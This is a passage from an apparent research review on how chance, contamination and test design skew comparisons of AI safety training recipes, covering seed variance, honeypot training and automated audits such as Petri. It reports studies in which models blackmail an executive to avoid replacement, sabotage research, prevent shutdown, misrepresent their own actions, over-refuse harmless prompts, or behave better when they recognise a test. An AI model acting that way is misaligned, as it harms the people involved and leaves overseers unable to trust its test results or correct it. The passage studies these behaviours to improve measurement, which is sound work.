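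The team also tested whether the pattern was specific to Tülu 3's safety data. They replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the SFT mix with the same number from other public datasets and left the DPO stage unchanged. On the main corpus, models with the same base correlated at 0.966 and models from different pretraining runs at 0.788. The gap of 0.178 is almost the same as the 0.175 found with Tülu 3's data. The replacement was not quite complete, since about 4% of the preference pairs still used prompts from the removed examples. The test shows only that the variation persists with different safety data, not which set of safety data is better.

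The largest models had 1 billion parameters. The same gap appeared at 150 million and 300 million, but nobody has repeated the experiment on models of the size that companies release, partly because pretraining takes so much compute. Each 1-billion-parameter pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours, compared with 30 for fine-tuning, and Chang and colleagues cite 7-billion-parameter runs that took about 15,000 each.

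The effect of the fine-tuning seed is the most relevant figure for comparing fine-tuning recipes, because both recipes can start from the same base model. But the result may then be specific to that base model, as Lu and colleagues found when they changed only the last 1% of the pretraining text.

### Fine-tuning seeds and stopping points

Changing the order of the training examples can noticeably change a safety score. In a side experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Chang and colleagues kept the SFT model fixed and repeated only the DPO stage with three seeds. On a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate ranged from 29.7% to 37.3%. On WildJailbreak, the rates differed by up to 6.3 points. A repeat with identical seeds stayed within 1.6 points of the original on every test, so most of this variation came from the order of the preference pairs.

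Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found similar variation after fine-tuning on ordinary data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing any questions about safety. They used five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including some further runs, they tested 150 checkpoints on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench.

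The largest difference between seeds was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, which complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with the other. Some of this gap comes from random sampling of responses, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. Scores generally varied more between repeated tests for fine-tuned models than for the models they started from.

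Fine-tuning on the original datasets made every model substantially more harmful on average, an effect large enough to be clear despite the variation between runs. A higher temperature, which makes a model's outputs more random, also made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have concluded the opposite. Neither dataset was designed to teach refusal, so runs of a safety recipe could vary more or less than these did.

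In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied safety recipes for fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda, while still answering factual questions about politics. They trained three of their recipes with a second seed and compared the two runs after each of up to 12 passes. The table shows the largest differences they found between seeds.

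| Measure | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Over-refusal on XSTest, harmless prompts with alarming words | 8.0 points |
| Over-refusal on harmless political prompts | 6.5 points |
| Refusal of political manipulation | 4.1 points |
| Refusal of the harmful counterparts of the harmless prompts | 3.1 points |
| Unsafe responses on general tests of harm | 2.3 points |

Over-refusal varied most, as it did when Chang and colleagues changed the DPO seed. A researcher who measures only harmful responses may therefore underestimate how much over-refusal varies by chance.

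These differences between seeds help separate the paper's strong results from its weaker ones. One experiment added to the training data harmless political prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. Over-refusal on new prompts of this kind fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, far more than variation between seeds could explain. Refusal of their harmful counterparts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. That drop of about 4 points is only slightly larger than the biggest difference between seeds, but similar experiments on two models showed drops of 3 and 4 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

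López-Ávila and colleagues describe the second seed as a sensitivity check, and two runs are too few for much more than that. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate from two runs. With five runs, it is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

When training stops can affect the results as much as the random seed. A model trained with one of the team's recipes refused 25.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts after four passes through the training data and 13.2% after twelve. In several runs, longer training reduced over-refusal but increased harmful responses, so a researcher could make the same recipe look more cautious or more helpful by choosing a different checkpoint.

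The team mostly avoided this problem by comparing recipes after the same number of passes instead of choosing the best checkpoint for each. The same number of passes can still mean different amounts of training, because the largest mixture the team described had 62,234 examples, while its refusal data alone had about 40,000. A researcher who wants to compare each recipe at its best can instead use a validation set to choose the checkpoints, applying the same rule to both recipes.

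### The variance of a difference

A researcher trains *n* models with each of two recipes, A and B, and tests them all on the same *m* prompts, with *s* responses per prompt. *D* is the measured difference between their average failure rates. If the runs are independent and the prompts are a random sample, its variance is

$$\text{Var}(D) = \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{resp}}^2}{nms}$$

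The first term is the variation between runs. σ_run is the standard deviation of the failure rates that different runs of one recipe would have on an unlimited supply of prompts. The factor of 2 appears because both recipes contribute and the formula assumes, for simplicity, that they have the same σ_run. Adding prompts cannot reduce this term because it does not contain *m*.

The second term comes from the choice of prompts. σ_A and σ_B measure how much each recipe's failure rate varies from one prompt to another, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of rates. A prompt that is hard for one recipe is usually hard for the other, so using the same prompts for both removes much of this variation from the comparison. If each recipe were tested on its own random prompts, ρ would be zero.

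The third term comes from sampling the responses. For a test that each response either passes or fails, σ²_resp is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the prompts, where *p* is the failure rate on one prompt.

The formula has no separate term for the choice of checkpoint. If the stopping rule is fixed in advance, any variation it causes is part of σ_run. If the researcher picks the checkpoint with the best test score, the choice adds bias, which averaging over more runs won't remove.

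The table below uses σ_run = 3 points, σ_A = σ_B = 35, ρ = 0.8 and σ_resp = 36, with one response per prompt. Apart from σ_run, these values are close to what Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models imply for pairs from different pretraining runs. The three middle columns are in squared points, and the standard error is the square root of their sum.

| Runs per recipe | Prompts | Run term | Prompt term | Response term | Standard error |
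|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 18.0 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 4,000 | 18.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 400 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 points |

Using ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error by less than a fifth, while using four times as many training runs nearly halves it. With one run per recipe, the standard error cannot fall below 4.2 points, regardless of the number of prompts.

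### How many runs are enough

Suppose recipe A is really 3 points better than recipe B, runs of each vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test is large enough that the other two terms hardly matter. With one run of each, the worse recipe will score higher about 24% of the time. Chang and colleagues found a similar rate for pairs of pretraining corpora, where comparing one model from each contradicted the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

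To detect a true difference of δ points at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of runs per recipe is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 9 \times 7.84}{9} \approx 15.7$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level, which limits false alarms to 5% when the recipes are equally good. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 16 runs per recipe, or 32 in total. Because the researcher must also estimate σ_run from these runs, an exact calculation adds about one more per recipe.

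The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected. Detecting a gap of 6 points takes about 4 runs per recipe, and a gap of 1.5 points takes about 63. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, 32 runs of SFT and DPO would take about 8,600 GPU-hours. Few comparisons of models of that size can therefore detect differences of a point or two, however many prompts they use.

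### Pairing runs on shared base models

Researchers can use fewer training runs if they apply both recipes to each base model and compare the scores within each pair. A base model that is unusually hard to make safe affects both scores, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the effect.

Chang and colleagues found standard deviations of 2.7 points between base models from the same corpus and 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds. On those figures, base models account for about 62% of the variance between runs. If the 9 squared points in the sample-size example divide in the same way, 5.6 come from the base model and 3.4 from fine-tuning. Pairing removes the first part:

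$$n = \frac{2 \times 3.4 \times 7.84}{9} \approx 5.9$$

The researcher then needs about 8 base models, each trained once with each recipe, instead of 16 separate runs per recipe. An approximate calculation gives about 6, but it is less accurate with so few pairs.

This saving depends on the base model shifting both recipes' scores by the same amount. If the gap between the recipes varies across base models with a standard deviation of 3 points, the simple formula gives about 14 pairs and most of the saving disappears. The reversals between model sizes and families in earlier experiments show that this can happen.

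Using one base model for every run also removes the variation between base models. About 6 runs per recipe would again be enough by the simple formula, but the conclusion would apply only to that base model. Using the same fine-tuning seed for both recipes helps much less than using the same base model, because the same seed produces unrelated sequences of examples when the datasets differ.

### Why comparing the best runs is biased

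Researchers sometimes run each recipe several times and compare only the best runs. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) tested this practice by comparing a method with itself. For each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in text, they trained 100,000 small neural networks that differed only in their random seeds. They then divided the networks at random between two imaginary methods.

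Since the methods were identical, a test at the 5% level should have found a significant difference in about 5% of comparisons. When Reimers and Gurevych compared single networks, the test found one in 10.7% to 34.5% of comparisons, depending on the task. When they used a separate validation set to pick the best of 50 networks for each method and compared those two, the rate was still 9.4% to 29.1%. Choosing from 100 networks instead of 50 hardly helped on the one task for which they report it.

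These networks are much older and smaller than current language models, but the mistake is the same. The significance test checks whether one particular network would beat another on more examples from the same source, which may well be true. It doesn't check whether training again would produce the same winner. Validation scores also predicted test scores poorly, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.42, so the network with the best validation score often had an unremarkable test score.

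Comparing best runs also favours recipes whose results vary more, even when both get the same number of attempts. Suppose recipe A has an average safety score of 80 with a standard deviation of 1, while recipe B has an average of 79 with a standard deviation of 3. The average and the expected extremes of ten runs are:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Average run | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Best of ten | 81.5 | 83.6 |
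| Worst of ten | 78.5 | 74.4 |

Recipe B looks 2 points better when judged by its best run, but it is worse on average and much worse in an unlucky run. This distortion grows with the number of methods compared. Among about 150 equally good methods, the top score would be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

Comparing recipes by their best runs is fair only if a developer will train ten models and release the best. The recipe's cost then includes all ten runs, and the chosen model needs a fresh test because the score used to select it is probably too high. Someone who plans to train once should compare the averages and also look at the worst runs, since their own run could turn out like any of the ten.

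## When a recipe trains on what the test measures

Repeated training runs can show that recipe A reliably beats recipe B on a test, but not why. A's training data may simply be more like the test than B's. Suppose the model is again acting as a company's email agent, and the test records whether it blackmails an executive who plans to replace it. Training data can prepare a model for this test in three ways.

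| What the data contains | Example | Found by a search for shared wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied test items | The same emails, with a good response | Usually |
| The same kind of scenario | A ship-repair system could sabotage the rival system that may replace it | Rarely |
| The general principle | A user asks whether to get round a slow approval rule at work, and the assistant gives careful advice | Almost never |

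Copied items, which researchers call contamination, spoil a test because the model can repeat a memorised response. The other two kinds of data are legitimate, since a developer who wants to prevent blackmail has good reason to train a model on situations that tempt it to blackmail someone. They still make recipes harder to compare, because a model that has learned to behave well in one kind of scenario can get the same score as one that has learned to behave well more generally.

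### What a search for copied text misses

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for shared wording, as the Tülu 3 and SmolTalk teams did. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a recent version of this search. The developers indexed every run of eight words in the test items, looked for matches in each training document, and gave more weight to rare phrases. Even in the worst-affected dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched, and most of the documents they removed were near-exact copies. They searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report.

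A low match rate doesn't rule out other kinds of overlap. As *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out, paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data based on a test can remain after a developer deletes the original questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common this is. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model everything it needs to solve that item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. The team then tested several developers' published filters on these duplicates. The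 best single filter removed 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

To see whether the duplicates matter, the team split several benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, even though the training data contained no version of the questions in the second half. Training on texts that resembled MuSR questions but were not duplicates barely changed the score. When duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, the team's estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

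Scores on a related test of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the model learned something specific to MuSR. That comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on the puzzles, but the gains were also smaller on other benchmarks. The experiment shows that holding out a random half of a test doesn't guarantee a fair measure of general ability.

### Training on honeypots or on advice

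Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem in alignment training. Their test used three honeypots, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The team first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test and collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. SFT on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it was more likely to reason about its ethical obligations.

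| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, ordinary good responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, better ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so the improvement from 15% to 3% does not seem to come from the amount of data.

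The advice dataset is much less like the test. In each scenario, a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight asks the assistant what to do. The assistant has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own. Claude based each scenario on a section of Anthropic's constitution, revised the user's message, drafted a response and then rewrote the response to fit the constitution better.

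Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised the misalignment rate to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewriting raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no training. The subject of the data therefore had very little effect without the improved responses, so two developers could both report that they train on ethical advice and get very different results.

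The model trained on the advice dataset also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader test, an older version of Anthropic's automated audit that covers many kinds of misconduct. It did better than the models trained on either amount of honeypot data. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like those in the honeypot test did not reduce misalignment on the audit's held-out measures.

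They see the same pattern in Anthropic's products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment with Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

The 1% figure for the advice dataset probably makes it look somewhat better than it is. The team used the honeypots to judge many versions of its data, so the honeypots were not strictly a held-out test, even though nothing like them appeared in the advice data. This makes the audit result more important.

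### What equal scores leave open

The large honeypot dataset and the advice dataset tie on the honeypot test, so that test alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A recipe's improvement on a test can be written as

$$\text{improvement} = g + s$$

where *g* is the part that carries over to other situations and *s* is the part that helps only in scenarios like the test. An improvement of 21 points could consist of 18 general points and 3 specific ones, or of 2 and 19. The test measures only the sum. A second test, unlike the training data of either recipe, gives a better idea of *g*.

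A recipe with a slightly worse score can therefore be the better choice. Training close to the test also makes the test less useful, because a low rate of blackmail is then weak evidence about the misconduct that the test was a proxy for. This is less of a concern when the problem is narrow. For example, Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, since resisting that jailbreak is the whole aim.

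### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers who compare general capability have instead proposed preparing all the models equally well for the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it, a method now known as train-before-test.

They tried it on 56 base models. At the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the gap on each test was half a point and no longer statistically significant. To check the method, they deliberately created an unfair advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models on task data, which put the copies ahead of the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Giving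 both groups the same further training reduced those leads to 0.6 points.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 models. They then measured how far two benchmarks agree about the order of the models, using Kendall's tau:

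$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of models, *C* is the number of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The average tau rose from 0.52 without the common training to 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks order differently is (1 − τ)/2. That share fell from 24% to 12%, or from about 440 to 220 of the 1,830 model pairs.

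Train-before-test may also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats a public ranking as a game. The benchmark's designer first chooses how to test the models. The developers, whose models differ in underlying quality, then decide simultaneously how much to spend on raising their scores. A Nash equilibrium is a set of decisions from which no developer can gain by changing only its own. The paper proves that the game has no such equilibrium under the usual way of testing.

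Suppose two developers are competing for first place on a test. Without special preparation, model A would score 70 and model B would score 68. Each extra point costs one unit of money, and first place is worth five units.

1. B's developer buys slightly more than two points and takes the lead.
2. A's developer buys enough to regain it, and the two keep outbidding each other.
3. When the lead costs more than five units, B's developer gives up and spends nothing.
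4. A's developer no longer needs its extra points and stops paying for them, so B's developer can profitably start again.

*Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, train-before-test (which it calls tune-before-test) leads to a single equilibrium in which the models rank by underlying quality. In the invented case, common training would provide most of the gains from special preparation. If each further point then cost ten units, B's developer would have to spend twenty to win a prize worth five. Neither developer would therefore spend anything, and A would come first.

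A practical weakness is that somebody has to choose the common training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. The choice could change how models rank if some benefit more than others from a given dataset.

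Wang and Heckel train the model on the test questions themselves. Their method applies reinforcement learning first to one solved problem, then to the test questions without their answers, where it rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. To check for overfitting, they trained on half of a test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

### Why the method fits alignment poorly

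Train-before-test measures how well a model can perform after more training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call this the model's potential, but they recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use. Researchers comparing alignment recipes usually study how a model behaves as the recipe left it, and giving every model the same extra training can erase the difference they want to measure.

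For example, in the same study, Google's Gemma 2 9B base model ranked 1st on one question-answering benchmark, and the version Google had fine-tuned as an assistant ranked 17th. After the common training, they ranked 1st and 2nd. The base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5 14B went from 2nd and 24th to 3rd and 4th. Most of the effect of each developer's fine-tuning on these rankings had disappeared.

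Wang and Heckel found something similar in mathematics. Models fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than their shared 7-billion-parameter base model, but the gap nearly vanished after all the models, including the base, received the same training. Only a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task, and that the base model could already reason roughly as well as the fine-tuned models.

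The corresponding conclusion about alignment would often be wrong. Suppose recipe A leaves a model that complies with 4% of harmful requests, recipe B leaves one that complies with 12%, and common safety training brings both down to 1%. The models tie after this training because it repeats what recipe A had already done. A's advantage was still real, since people who used the two models before the common training would have received three times as many harmful responses from B.

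The proof about incentives has the same limitation. It treats a model's underlying quality as the thing to be ranked and preparation for the benchmark as a distortion. When two alignment recipes start from the same base model, the underlying quality is the same, and the researcher wants to compare the fine-tuning.

Choosing the common data would also be harder than in mathematics. Anthropic's first two honeypot datasets had similar scenarios and equally good conduct, yet one led to a misalignment rate of 15% and the other to 3%, so a common alignment dataset would in effect add a third recipe to the comparison. Wang and Heckel's alternative, rewarding the most frequent answer, wouldn't help because it works only if that answer is usually right. A model that gives in to most harmful requests would learn to give in more often.

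Common training doesn't always erase differences, however. The versions of Claude that Anthropic trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage through the same reinforcement learning as the version without them. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found even clearer persistence when the later training had a different aim. He used DPO to make four open models safer as agents, then used it again to make them more helpful, and calculated

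$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S, H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

where *S* is safety training, *H* is helpfulness training, and *S, H* is the first followed by the second. A value of 0 means that the second stage removed the whole benefit of the first, and 1 means that it removed none. The result was 84%. Plaut had expected the helpfulness training to do much more damage, as earlier studies of chat models had found.

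Common training is therefore informative when it is unrelated to the test, because it shows how well safe behaviour lasts. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses GSM8K maths problems for this purpose. The original form of train-before-test suits a developer who is choosing a base model and wants to know which one will respond best to alignment training.

### Holding out whole families of scenarios

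To compare recipes, it makes more sense to change the test than the models. The researcher groups scenarios into families by their basic structure, such as an agent that can avoid being replaced by harming someone. Some families stay out of the training data and out of every decision about which version of a recipe to keep. The researcher then reports scores separately for the familiar and unfamiliar families. A recipe that does well only on the familiar ones has probably taught the model little that generalizes.

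Holding out individual scenarios is not enough. Plaut, for instance, trained on 72 of the 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test that simulates tools for agents, and tested on the other 72. This prevents models from memorising the test tasks, but both halves come from the same benchmark, so the 84% may not apply to very different situations. He removed another kind of overlap by using different judge models to score the training examples and the final test.

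The held-out families also have to differ from the training data of both recipes. Anthropic's honeypots closely resembled one of its training datasets and not the other, which gave the honeypot data an advantage. A test made up of requests for ethical advice would have favoured the advice data. Researchers can check for such overlap by comparing the meaning of the training and test items. Spiesberger and colleagues used one model to find the closest matches in the training data and another to judge whether each was a real duplicate. The second model identified nearly all the close equivalents but missed up to 30% of the less direct ones. Outsiders can run this check only if the developer publishes the training data.

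Deciding where one family ends and another begins takes judgement. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied standing instructions to ordinary chat-based safety training. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering them, yet the model improved faster on the honeypots, which involve tools. The honeypots differ from that recipe's training data in subject but are closer to it in format, so whether they count as a new family depends on which of the two the researcher goes by.

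As with base models, adding prompts cannot make up for having too few families. If the gap between two recipes has a standard deviation of 10 points across families, reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes at least sixteen families, and it is hard to write sixteen that really differ.

Held-out families also become less useful with time. Once published, they can enter the pretraining corpora of later models. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, but the pretraining data of newer models may include it. Developers who repeatedly check their recipes against the same families and keep the best one will gradually fit their recipes to those families too, which is why competitions keep their final tests hidden. Hiding the families doesn't help if a model can recognise any artificial scenario as a test,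 because it may then behave well in every family and still misbehave in real use.

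## Automated audits, judges and models that recognise tests

Testing recipes on many unfamiliar kinds of scenario takes a lot of writing, because each scenario needs a setting, tools and believable responses to whatever the model does. In an automated audit, a language model called the auditor does most of this writing. It talks with the model under study, and a judge scores the transcript.

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Researchers have also used it as a final test of competing fine-tuning methods.

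### From a seed instruction to a score

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an audit that runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario and the behaviour to look for. In one, a hospital administrator asks an AI system to review a patient's case. The files reveal that managers shut down systems that favour expensive treatments, and the model can switch off its own monitoring.
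2. The auditor writes the model's standing instructions, invents tools for it and plays the user.
3. The model under study responds, and the auditor makes up the results of any tools it uses. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.
4. The judge picks out the relevant passages of the transcript, then rates it from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
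5. The researcher averages the ratings over all transcripts and rescales them to between 0 and 1.

Because the auditor adapts to each response, two models given the same seed don't face quite the same test. Some early versions of the auditor also asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know about a company's wrongdoing, so they tested whether the model would follow a hint rather than act on its own. As the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the model under study in about 10% of transcripts.

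### Why the choice of scenarios matters

Suppose 20 of 181 seeds give a model a real chance to deceive its user, and the model averages 0.5 on those and 0 on the rest. Its deception score is 0.055. Adding 20 more such seeds raises the score to 0.100, although the model hasn't changed. A second model that averages 0.25 on the same seeds goes from 0.028 to 0.050, so it scores half as high as the first either way. For this reason, Anthropic advises users to compare models with one another and to put little weight on the absolute values.

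If a rating covers several kinds of conduct, as Petri's broad "misaligned behavior" rating does, even the ranking of two models can depend on the mix of scenarios. For example, if model X flatters users more and model Y sabotages more, which one scores worse can depend on how many scenarios test for flattery and how many for sabotage.

| | Flattery seeds | Sabotage seeds | Average, 80% flattery seeds | Average, 20% flattery seeds |
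|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Model Y | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, enlarged the seed library from 111 to 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed on every model, producing 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judged every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model.

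Those scores carry less information than 1,086 independent ones would, because three judges who read the same transcript mostly agree. If their scores correlate at ρ, three scores carry as much information as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.7, that is 1.25, so the 1,086 scores are equivalent to about 450 independent ones. The effective number is even lower because each seed appears twice.

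Anthropic reports these main differences between developers' models:

- Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results and were about equal. Both rarely cooperated with misuse or deceived users.
- GPT models were the least likely to take drastic actions that nobody had requested.
- Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. It would act without being asked and then misrepresent what it had done.
- Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less often than recent Claude models.

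The last result makes the first harder to interpret, because the Claude models may have scored well partly because they recognised the test. Anthropic also wrote the seeds, and by default it ran its own and OpenAI's models without extended reasoning.

### Making audits more realistic

Simulated users often reveal that a conversation is a test. Anthropic compared an automated auditor's messages with real chats and found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did and asked nearly six times as many questions per message.

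Petri 2.0 uses two methods to make its tests harder to recognise. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten, and the team rewrote the older seeds to include more concrete background. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so a model that had recognised 20% of the scenarios would still recognise about 10.5% after a 47.3% reduction.

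The changes also reduced how often several models took initiative without being asked. When the team read the transcripts, it found that the opportunities to misbehave now came later, in the middle of mundane material, and that some models missed them, which probably explains the drop. A model that misses an opportunity gets the same score as one that declines it. Suppose recipe A's model notices 90% of the opportunities and takes 10% of those, while recipe B's notices 50% and takes 16%. A's model misbehaves in 9% of transcripts and B's in 8%, so B looks safer only because its model notices fewer opportunities. To avoid this, the judge can record whether the model noticed the opportunity.

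Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions used in deployed products), tool definitions and codebases. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one real, and asked which was the test. An audit's realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as the real transcript, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%. In scenarios designed to elicit cheating on a coding task, the real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

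The real materials helped much less in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate there was close to zero even with them. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%. Some situations are so unusual that a model has reason to suspect a test no matter how realistic the details are.

Petri 3.0, released later in 2026, has an add-on that goes further. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* (2026) describes how it runs the model under study inside the software that developers use to deploy coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI). That software supplies its own system prompt and tools, so the auditor no longer has to invent them. Researchers comparing two recipes should run both models in the same software, because running each company's model in its own product adds another difference between them.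 Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI developer controls it.

### How recognising tests can reverse a ranking

Let *t* be the share of test scenarios that a model recognises, *c* its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, and *u* its rate when it does not. The test then measures

$$M = t\,c + (1-t)\,u$$

In this invented example, recipe B makes the model worse behaved but better at recognising tests.

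| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour when unaware of a test (*u*) | 12% | 16% |
| Misbehaviour when aware of a test (*c*) | 2% | 2% |
| Tests recognised (*t*) | 20% | 60% |
| Measured misbehaviour (*M*) | 10.0% | 7.6% |

B looks better in the audit but misbehaves more often in real use, if neither model suspects a test there. With these figures, B scores better in the audit whenever it recognises more than 43% of the scenarios as tests.

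This can happen without any scheming by the model. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes strategic dependence on test cues from incidental dependence, where a model has merely overfitted to the regular features of tests. A recipe with thousands of honeypot examples could plausibly cause such overfitting. The paper also argues formally that if models can condition on these cues, no finite set of behavioural tests can identify an aligned model, because a model that misbehaves only when the cues are absent would produce the same results, however many scenarios with the same cues are added.

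Fine-tuning changes how often models mention that they might be being tested. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) sent 444 harmful requests to versions of the model saved throughout training and checked its written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher after SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and rose by about half on average during reinforcement learning.

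The training data explains the effect of SFT fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT responses, and 21% of its responses to 6,735 safety prompts mentioned a possible test, so SFT trained the model to do the same. In the DPO data, 8% of the chosen responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones mentioned a possible test. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that DPO lowered awareness because 8% is less than 21%. A reader of their post objected that DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, so it should have raised awareness. The objection seems right, which leaves the fall after DPO unexplained.

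### What recognition does to behaviour

Models often behave better in transcripts where they mention a test, but this alone doesn't show that awareness improved their behaviour, because blatantly harmful requests make models more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared responses to the same question that mentioned a test with those that did not. The effect on refusals varied widely during training, though it seemed to grow during reinforcement learning.

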